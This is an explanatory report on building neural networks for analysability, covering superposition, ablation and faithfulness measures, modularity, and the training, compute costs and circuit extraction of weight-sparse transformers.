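# Weight-sparse and modular neural networks built for analyzability

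## Why networks are built to be analysed, and the terms needed to judge them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does well on examples. Usually, no one knows what a given weight in the finished network is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a network's weights and intermediate values to find out how it arrives at its output.

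Most interpretability research studies networks already trained in the ordinary way. A smaller line of research changes the training. It may force most of the weights to zero, send each input through a few of many sub-networks, or confine a function to a known region. Researchers hope that the finished network can then be divided into parts that a person can read and check. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how ordinary networks store information. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, so this section defines transformer terms first.

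### What is inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the residual stream, and each number in it is a channel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the stream as the place where the model's components exchange information. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

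$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through the layer, after attention has added its output. Because the layers only add to the stream, its final value is a sum of contributions, and one can examine what each component contributed.

The attention part consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, and converts the matches into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

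The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its output, called its activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, with inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 2, so the activation is also 2. In a dense model, almost all weights are nonzero, so each neuron has a nonzero weight for practically every channel.

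During pretraining, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The average over a large body of text is the next-token loss, or pretraining loss. Lower is better, and researchers often use it as their only measure of a language model's capability.

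### Three concepts in two neurons

The obvious way to interpret a neural network is to pick a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it strongly, and see what they have in common. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They explored superposition as an explanation, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

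*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative here, and represents three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the concepts present. To read a concept back, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adds the two products, and applies ReLU.

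| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A, B, C as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readings for the other two are −0.5, ReLU sets them to zero, and the recovery is exact. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, so the layer looks exactly as it does on an empty input and no later computation can tell the two cases apart. The literature calls these errors interference.

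Neuron 1 is positive for A and negative for both B and C. Setting it to zero removes A and reduces B and C to three quarters of their strength. Setting neuron 2 to zero instead leaves A unchanged but turns B into a quarter of B plus a quarter of C. Neither neuron's function can be described both briefly and accurately. It is also impossible to strengthen one concept without affecting the others. For example, adding A to an input that contains B halves the reading for B. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this as a direct consequence of superposition. Single weights are also hard to interpret, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes. A circuit is the set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

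Training produces this arrangement because interference adds little error when concepts are rare. Shi and colleagues compare two ways for one neuron to handle two concepts, each present with probability $p$. If the neuron represents one concept and ignores the other, the expected squared error is $p$. If it stores both, one as a positive activation and the other as a negative, it fails only when they occur together, and the expected squared error is $2p^2$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, storing both reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller.

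Elhage and colleagues saw the same switch in training. They gave a two-neuron layer five concepts of differing importance. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

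It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that it occurs. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, two neurons both respond to both concepts, even though the concepts don't interfere and rotating back recovers them fully. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be a sign of superposition, or only a sign that the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. In both cases, checking neurons one at a time doesn't separate the concepts.

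### Switching a part off

Setting neuron 1 to zero was an ablation, which means switching off a component to see what changes. The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 9 and 11, and later layers depend on receiving roughly 10. Zero ablation removes both the variation and the baseline of 10, and most of the damage may come from losing the baseline. Mean ablation keeps the baseline and removes only the variation.

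*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies mainly on zero ablation but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and it repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zeros can push a model well away from its usual activations and make its outputs noisy. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input contains a Python list, for example, the mean still carries the information that there is a list. Interpreting a mean-ablation result therefore requires knowing which inputs were averaged.

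Researchers use ablation to test circuits. They ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. What they are after is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the full model performs, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns it into a number:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

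Here $m$ is a performance score averaged over inputs, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 10, the fully ablated model scores 2 and the circuit scores 9, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 7/8. One can also ablate the circuit and keep the rest. If the behaviour survives, the model has another way to produce the same answer, so the circuit is incomplete.

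### Explaining a model afterwards, or constraining it first

One way to analyse a dense model is to look for better units than neurons. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with each direction ideally standing for one concept. Such post-hoc methods work on the models people actually use and don't change their abilities, but they explain the rewritten activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits found with such methods may partly reflect the chosen abstraction rather than the model's own mechanism.

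Interpretability by design restricts a model before or during training so that the model's own parts become the units of analysis. This report covers structural restrictions, which only limit how the parts connect or which of them run. They don't specify which concepts the network must use, unlike concept bottleneck models, which pass the computation through a list of concepts that people wrote in advance.

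Gao and colleagues train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, by constraining the L0 norm, the count of nonzero weights. In this work, a node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A neuron with only a few edges has little room to spread a concept over many channels.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so only part of the model runs on each token. Gao and colleagues class these models as dense because almost all the weights inside the experts are nonzero. Any gain in readability therefore has to come from how computation is divided among the experts.

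Researchers can also impose modules directly by penalising or blocking connections that cross module boundaries. For example, in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) give every neuron a position in space and penalise long connections more than short ones.

### Separate wiring and separate function

A module is a part of a network that has many internal connections, few connections to the rest, and its own function. This definition combines two properties that need not occur together. Structural modularity is separation visible in the connections, while functional modularity is separation visible in the effects of using or removing the parts.

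Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built about the simplest modular network possible to see whether the structure brings the function with it. It had two halves of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside, and each half received an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore have recognised its own digit and sent the other half a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of the possible connections between the halves that actually existed. They measured structural modularity as

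$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0, with every connection present, to 0.5, with none.

At $Q$ = 0.35, with about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections, the halves showed little or no specialisation. Two of Béna and Goodman's three measures of specialisation began to rise only above $Q$ = 0.49, with fewer than 1 per cent of the cross-connections left. The third rose earlier, but only slightly until about $Q$ = 0.4. A drawing of the wiring would have shown two distinct blocks at values of $Q$ well below those at which the blocks did different jobs. Their later article, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), reports similar findings across several variants of the architecture. It adds that specialisation appears only when the features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and preferentially when resources are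 tight. These are toy networks, and there is no reason to expect the same thresholds in a transformer, but they do show that blocks in the wiring do not by themselves establish separate functions.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction, at least at the level of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, chose two that share no computational requirements, and tried to disable each while sparing the other. In networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), ablating sets of neurons failed, with a separation score of 0.00. Ablating directions that combine neurons worked much better, with a score of 0.37 when the directions came from a rotation of the neuron axes and 0.47 when they could also be skewed. The two functions were therefore separable even though no group of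 neurons specialised in either. Saha and colleagues did not examine the connections, so their result suggests but does not establish that a network can have functional modules without structural ones. They also needed an optimisation procedure to find the directions. Imposed structure is meant to make the boundary between modules visible without such a search.

### Sampled inputs and every permitted input

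All the ablation scores and specialisation measures above come from running networks on examples. They are average-case findings, which hold over inputs sampled from some distribution, whereas a worst-case guarantee holds for every permitted input.

The layer with three concepts shows how much average and worst-case error can differ. If each concept is present independently in one input out of a hundred, all three occur together in one input out of a million. A test on 100,000 random inputs would include no such input about nine times in ten, and the average error would look excellent. Yet the layer fails completely when all three concepts are present, and anyone who knew the directions could deliberately produce an input that makes it fail.

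Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A safety guarantee has to cover inputs nobody has tested, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The guarantee therefore has to come from reasoning about the model's internals, which people hope readable parts will make easier.

The simplest way to bound a neuron's sum over all inputs is to assume the worst about each input separately and add up the results. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1, and weights of size 0.1, its sum cannot exceed 100. But if the inputs vary independently and evenly over their range, the sum's typical size is about 2, so the bound is correct but nearly useless, and the gap can grow from layer to layer. With four inputs, the bound is 0.4 and the typical size is about 0.1. Fewer connections therefore leave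 a smaller gap between a neuron's worst case and its normal behaviour, and well-separated modules might allow a proof about one module with little mention of the others. Soligo and colleagues say, more cautiously, that interpretability enables formal verification in some cases, and that in complex, incompletely defined settings it helps with auditing and direct intervention instead.

Readable does not mean proven, however. Someone who labels a neuron "opening bracket" after looking at a thousand examples has made another average-case finding.

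### What to ask of each design

Three questions apply to all of these designs: what can someone check separately, what disadvantages does the constraint bring, and does the structure remain when large networks are trained end to end?

An analyst may check a weight, a neuron, a circuit, an expert or a whole module. Checking a part separately is most useful when the result still holds once the part runs in the full network. It also matters whether the check covers all inputs or only a sample.

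Researchers commonly measure capability cost in three ways. They can train a constrained and a dense model with the same amount of compute and compare their losses, measure how much more compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss, or compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3 per cent, and that a constraint raises it by 10 per cent. The constrained model then needs a little over three doublings to match the dense model's loss, so "10 per cent higher loss" and "about nine times the compute" describe the same result. Benchmarks can fail to show any difference if the questions are so easy that both models answer them, or so hard that both guess.

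An efficiency figure may cover training, running the model, or both. Gao and colleagues describe their weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and to run. When they compare circuits, they match sparse and dense models by pretraining loss, so the sparse model's circuits cannot be smaller merely because it predicts text less well.

End-to-end training optimises all parts of a network together on one final objective. For a language model, that objective is usually the next-token loss, which contains no term for readability, so training tends to keep any workaround to a constraint if the workaround lowers the loss. Barez and colleagues give the example of the softmax linear unit, an activation function in which a strong activation in one neuron suppressed the others in its layer. More neurons became monosemantic, but the suppressed neurons kept small activations in which many concepts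 remained mixed, and a later normalisation step could scale these back up. Tests of a new design therefore need to look for mixed concepts in the places the constraint does not cover, and to repeat the search when the model gets larger.

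## How a weight-sparse transformer is trained, and what it costs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept their models close to GPT-2, the company's 2019 language model. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they read up to 256 tokens at a time. The training data combined 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python code with 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python, all written by models of the GPT-4 family. The team hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to spot in small models without making the data too toy-like, but they did not test this choice.

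Training differs from normal practice at the end of each step, when the procedure sets most of the weights back to zero.

### One training step

Each training step begins as it would for a dense model. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of code, and the training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. AdamW, a standard optimiser, turns the gradient into an update. For every weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, called moments, and uses them to set the size of the update. It also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero.

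Then comes the mask. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the $k$ entries with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, and zeroes the rest:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{TopK}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Take a 4-by-4 matrix with $k = 4$, in which each row holds the input weights of one neuron. Before the step (left), four weights are nonzero. The AdamW update then gives the matrix on the right:

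$$\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0&0&0\\0&0&-0.50&0\\0&0.30&0&0\\0&0&0&0.70\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0.02&0.01&-0.03\\0.04&-0.02&-0.44&0.01\\0.03&0.18&0.02&-0.01\\-0.02&0.25&0.03&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

The update has filled in all twelve zeros. The four largest magnitudes are now 0.85, 0.72, 0.44 and 0.25, so the mask leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0&0&0\\0&0&-0.44&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0.25&0&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

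The fourth neuron has gained a connection and the third has lost its only one. Nobody chooses the wiring in advance, and it can keep changing during training as different weights become the $k$ largest. A zeroed weight starts the next step from zero, so it returns only if a single update makes it one of the $k$ largest. The jump from 0 to 0.25 in this example is exaggerated.

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues reach this fraction gradually by annealing the L0 norm, which is the number of nonzero weights. It falls linearly from fully dense to the target over the first half of training, or over the first 80 per cent for the largest, sparsest models. The learning rate, which scales every update, has to rise as the number of nonzero weights falls. They multiply the usual schedule by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, so a thousandfold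 drop in nonzero weights makes the learning rate about 32 times higher than it would otherwise be. Without this correction, annealing brought no benefit.

A bug made the embeddings, output matrix and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, instead of following the gradual schedule. The team left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability.

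They also compared the mask with an older method that adds a smooth approximation of the L0 norm to the loss as a penalty, so that training balances accuracy against the number of nonzero weights. When the penalty was strong, training often switched off all the weights, and the model stopped learning. To prevent this, the team set a minimum for the penalty, so that switching off weights beyond a certain point no longer reduced it. Even then, on a toy language task, the loss was slightly higher than with the mask at every sparsity level they tried.

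### The supporting choices

Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP block, can mix channels that the zeroed weights keep separate. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average over all channels. If four channels hold (4, 0, 0, 0), the average is 1 and the subtraction gives (3, −1, −1, −1), so three empty channels now carry a value. Gao and colleagues instead use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Here that is 2, so the result is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the empty channels stay at zero. RMSNorm's learned scaling factors can also be merged into the next weight matrix without adding any nonzero weights.

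The activations are also mildly sparse. At each node location, the model keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity helps on top of weight sparsity, but too much worsens the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

The bigram table is completely dense, unlike the rest of the model's sparse weights. It has one row and one column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 4.2 million entries, and the model adds the current token's row to its output scores. Without the table, some of the few available weights would have to memorise which token tends to follow which. The table also lowers the loss, and its density does little harm to interpretability because a person can read it directly as a list of these tendencies.

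Attention heads are small, with 16 channels each in most experiments. Small heads seemed more monosemantic to the team, but they run less efficiently, and the team calls its evidence anecdotal. Most of the models also have no positional embeddings, the inputs that encode each token's position. Leaving them out made little difference to the loss.

The third neuron in the example above lost all its input weights, so it can no longer respond to anything. Neurons that never become active (dead neurons) waste capacity. The mask therefore avoids zeroing a weight if this would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. With a minimum of one in the example, the 0.18 in the third row would have survived. Gao and colleagues doubt that the rule is worthwhile, because it raises the loss, its effect on interpretability is unclear, and it may keep irrelevant neurons that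 training would otherwise have removed. Someone who samples neurons at random from such a model may then underestimate how readable it is.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, doesn't include a compute multiple or a method that needs less compute. It repeats the other limit, that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability remains a challenge.

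A rough calculation shows where a factor of this size can come from. In GPT-2's usual proportions, eight layers of width 2,048 have about 400 million positions for weights, excluding embeddings. At a density of 1 in 1,000, about 400,000 of these hold a nonzero weight. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs nearly all language models, still performs all 400 million multiplications if it treats the matrices as dense. That is 1,000 times as many as needed, or 100 times at a density of 1 in 100. If a nonzero weight in a sparse model contributed about as much to capability as a weight in a dense model, a sparse model would also need 1,000 or 100 times the computation of an equally capable dense model at these densities.

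By the same calculation, ten million nonzero weights is already a lot. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, the model needs ten billion weight positions. Each position has a weight, a gradient and two AdamW moments, which at four bytes per number take up 160 gigabytes before the model processes any tokens.

Longer training doesn't help with readability either. A larger token budget lowered the pretraining loss, but it generally made the circuits bigger.

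### Why a GPU can't simply skip the zeros

Most of a modern GPU's speed comes from Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The GPU copies a contiguous tile of the matrix, up to 128 by 256, from its main memory into a small, fast memory, the Tensor Cores multiply it, and the results go back. This works because the location of every number is known in advance.

The mask keeps large weights wherever they occur, a pattern called unstructured sparsity. A tile of 128 by 256 has 32,768 entries, so at a density of 1 in 1,000 it contains about 33 nonzero weights on average. If these are scattered evenly, almost no tile is empty, so the chip can skip almost none of them and has to move and multiply the zeros too.

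A program can instead use the GPU's general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, which can fetch individual numbers from anywhere. They are much slower. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second (989 TFLOPs), and all the other units together manage about 60. Skipping zeros on the slow units takes less time than multiplying everything on the fast ones only if the density $d$ is low enough:

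$$\frac{d}{60} < \frac{1}{989} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d < 0.061$$

So the theoretical break-even point is a density of about 6 per cent, or 1 weight in 16. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the slow units were faster only below 1 per cent. This suggests that sparse code reaches at most about a sixth of its theoretical advantage, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time. If that ratio also holds at a density of 1 in 1,000, skipping the zeros removes 999 of every 1,000 individual multiplications but makes the matrix multiplication at most about ten times faster.

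Tensor Cores do support one regular kind of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double the speed. Gao and colleagues got some speedup from it, especially at densities between 1 and 50 per cent, but generally less than twofold.

Gao and colleagues consider it impossible for their kind of weight-sparse model to match dense models in efficiency, even on custom chips, because a chip that avoids moving zeros would have to route each nonzero weight individually from memory to the circuit that multiplies it. The wiring for all the possible routes takes up space that a dense chip fills with more multipliers.

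Better software has somewhat sped up models with irregular zeros when the sparsity is less extreme. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU programs for unstructured sparsity produced by L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of absolute values. A model with 2 billion parameters processed tokens 20.5 per cent faster and trained 21.9 per cent more efficiently. Gains of this size matter to a company with a large computing bill, but they are small compared with a factor of 100.

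### What stays dense during training

Training also requires computation that faster sparse multiplication would not remove. For each weight matrix, a training step computes three matrix products of about the same size. The forward pass multiplies the weights by the activations. The backward pass multiplies the weights by the error signal to send it to earlier layers, and combines the activations with the error signal to compute the gradient of the weights.

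Only the first two products contain the sparse weight matrix. The third multiplies two dense matrices and gives a gradient for every position, including the 999 in 1,000 that are currently zero. Almost all of these gradients end up unused, but the procedure still has to compute them. The mask selects the largest entries of $W + \Delta W$, so the procedure needs the updates of the absent weights to determine which of them should come back. In the 4-by-4 example, the old matrix alone could not have shown that the fourth neuron would gain a connection.

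AdamW's moments stay dense for a related reason. They determine the size of the next update, and therefore whether a zeroed weight can return. Gao and colleagues tried keeping moments only for the most important weights, using several definitions of importance. Training was always noticeably worse unless they kept too many moments for the saving to be worthwhile.

Annealing adds another dense phase. If the density falls steadily from 1 to nearly 0 in the first half of training and then stays there, its average over the whole run is about a quarter. Suppose that a perfect chip skipped every zero at no cost. The first two products would take a quarter of their dense time and the third would take all of it:

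$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Perfect hardware would therefore only halve the matrix computation in the current training recipe. To save more, researchers have to change the recipe as well. Running the trained model involves neither gradients nor annealing, so hardware is the main obstacle there.

### Sparse training for efficiency

Other research trains sparse models to reduce compute. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, report that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times less training compute. This is compatible with the result above, because the two concern very different degrees of sparsity and count compute differently.

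Wu and colleagues studied what happens when good text runs out and a model must be trained on the same text several times. They trained LLaMA-2-style language models in 500 runs, on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens and for up to 16 passes. The sparsity $S$, the fraction of weights that are zero, was 0, 50, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 per cent and stayed constant during training. Periodically, the procedure removed the smallest weights and switched on others at random. Random choice is cruder than Gao and colleagues' mask, but it doesn't require gradients for the absent weights.

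From these runs Wu and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$L = \frac{A\left[(1-S)^{\epsilon} + P\,S^{\mu}\right]}{N'^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} + E$$

$N'$ is the effective number of nonzero weights and $D'$ the effective number of training tokens, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The other letters, apart from $S$, are fitted constants. $P$ is negative, so for a fixed number of nonzero weights, adding zeros at first lowers the loss, because training has more positions to choose from for the same number of nonzero weights. The fitted $\epsilon$ is slightly below zero, which makes the first term in the brackets grow as $S$ approaches 1, so the improvement then levels off or reverses slightly. Wu and colleagues note that in earlier scaling laws, which assumed unlimited data, adding zeros only lowered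 the loss.

Sparsity also makes repeated text more useful. The effective amount of data is

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^*$ a constant that controls how quickly repetition stops helping. Wu and colleagues estimate $R^*$ at 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50 per cent sparsity. Sixteen passes over the same text are then worth about 5.3 passes' worth of new text to a dense model, and about 7.1 to the half-sparse one.

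The lowest loss comes at a sparsity of 45 to 50 per cent. Matching the best possible dense model with the least compute requires a sparsity of about 60 to 75 per cent, which is where the 8- to 10-fold saving appears. That saving needs qualifying because the dense model in the comparison was trained until it could gain nothing more from a fixed body of text, which is an inefficient use of compute. The estimates for 13 and 130 billion unique tokens also extend the formula far beyond the 2.6 billion used in the runs.

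Most importantly, the figure counts only operations on nonzero weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that current software often performs more operations than this, and they also analyse a count that includes the zeros. At 60 per cent sparsity, an 8-fold reduction in operations shrinks to about 3-fold if the chip multiplies the zeros too. At a density of 1 in 1,000, including the zeros multiplies the count by 1,000, which no plausible gain in data efficiency can offset.

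Mild sparsity is also of limited help in reading the network. A neuron with 2,048 possible inputs still has 1,024 of them at 50 per cent sparsity and 128 at 93.75 per cent, the highest level that Wu and colleagues tested. OpenAI's own account of the work by Gao and colleagues, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes neurons with only a few dozen connections. So far, people have found circuits they can draw by hand at much higher levels of sparsity than those that save compute.

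### Which costs could come down

Gao and colleagues separate the hardware limit, which they regard as fundamental, from the problems in the training procedure, which they believe are tractable.

| Source of the cost | Their view | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying irregular matrices | Fundamental | Better GPU programs can narrow the gap but not close it |
| Gradients for every position | Tractable | Approximate the selection of the largest weights, or spread it over many steps |
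| Moments for every position | Tractable | Use an optimiser that stores less, or accept somewhat worse training |
| Long dense phase | Tractable | Anneal within the first few steps, which gave a similar final loss in trials |
| Many dead neurons | Room for improvement | Find better ways to restart them |

They did not pursue most of these remedies, because rebuilding their code around sparse operations would have slowed their experiments. They are also interested in weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models, in which the router would leave whole blocks of weights unused on each token, and GPUs can easily skip such blocks.

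Even if every remedy in the lower four rows worked, an H100 would still do the model's useful multiplications on units about 16 times slower than its Tensor Cores. In a summary of the work, Gao and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain frontier models, the most capable of their time, directly this way. They aim for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so even this goal is far beyond tens of millions. OpenAI names extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability as two ways forward.

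No published weight-sparse language model appears to have passed the original limit since. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication of the main results, not a larger model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a related but smaller model, with five layers and 256 channels, on simple children's stories. Its weights are dense, but its activations are extremely sparse. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active for each token pass on their output.

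The model needed 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as a dense model with the same loss, but its neurons were much easier to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write a description of each of 100 neurons, then use only that description to guess which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for the dense one, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. An eightfold increase in neurons is far less than a hundredfold increase in compute, but this method leaves the connections as hard to read as those of a dense model, because each neuron still has a weight for practically every channel. The model also has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the top eight.

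Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large models could accommodate the extra width, since mixture-of-experts models already expand their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute. Their evidence comes from 35 small models trained on the same stories, so this remains a guess about much larger models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from existing dense models instead, and cite the substantial extra computation needed to train sparse ones as one reason.

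## The circuits read out of weight-sparse transformers

The sparsest models Gao and colleagues compare still have about 900,000 nonzero weights, far too many for a person to read one by one. The team therefore picks a narrow behaviour, searches for the smallest part of the model that can produce it, and tries to explain that part. They count the connections in that part to measure how readable the model is.

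### Twenty questions about Python

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, Python code breaks off where the model has to choose between two continuations. The prompts come in pairs with different right answers. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In others, it has to decide whether a loop header continues with `in` or with a colon, or use a file's name to decide whether the program should read or write the file.

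The target loss is 0.15 on most occasions. This corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

In these circuits, each query, key and value channel in an attention head is a separate node. A residual channel counts as a new node each time a block reads from it or writes to it, so the same channel can appear in a circuit as several nodes. The simplest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

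### Learning which nodes to switch off

With $n$ nodes there are $2^n$ possible circuits, so the team can't try them all. Instead, it leaves the model's weights alone and trains an on/off mask. Each node $i$ receives a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and a step function $\sigma$ turns this into 1 (on) or 0 (off). With $x_i$ as the node's normal activation and $\bar{x}_i$ as its average over the pretraining data, the node passes on

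$$\sigma(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1-\sigma(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar{x}_i$$

This mean-ablates every node outside the circuit. Training then adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes that are on and $\lambda$ sets the price of each node. At $\lambda$ = 0.0001, the value from which the team's tuning starts, switching off 100 nodes pays if it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

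The step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and can't guide training in adjusting $\tau_i$. The team handles this in the usual way, by keeping the step when running the model but computing the gradient as if the step were a smooth S-shaped curve. A simpler method, which keeps the nodes whose gradients suggest the most influence on the task loss, found much larger circuits than this method did at every target loss.

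After training, a bisection search finds the smallest number of nodes that reaches the target loss. Removing most of a model tends to leave its output probabilities badly calibrated, so the procedure also rescales and shifts the final scores. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The results also depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate, so an automatic tuner makes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Such an extensive search for a small circuit with a low loss may find one that the full model doesn't rely on. The replication in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits, but it also finds evidence of this problem.

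The same mask applies to every prompt in a task and every position in the prompt. A circuit therefore has to account for a behaviour across the whole task, which is harder than accounting for a single output.

Mean ablation also makes the circuits more complete. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so the nodes that copy it seem not to matter. An average over the pretraining data contains no particular name, so the circuit has to include the nodes that copy it. In early trials, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily with patching, but found the circuits unsatisfying when they inspected them.

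### Sixteen times fewer edges

The readability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges $E_t$ in the circuits for the 20 tasks:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{20} E_t\right)^{1/20}$$

Three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have an ordinary mean of 370 but a geometric mean of 100. A lower geometric mean is better, and halving the smallest circuit reduces it as much as halving the largest, so one very difficult task can't dominate the result.

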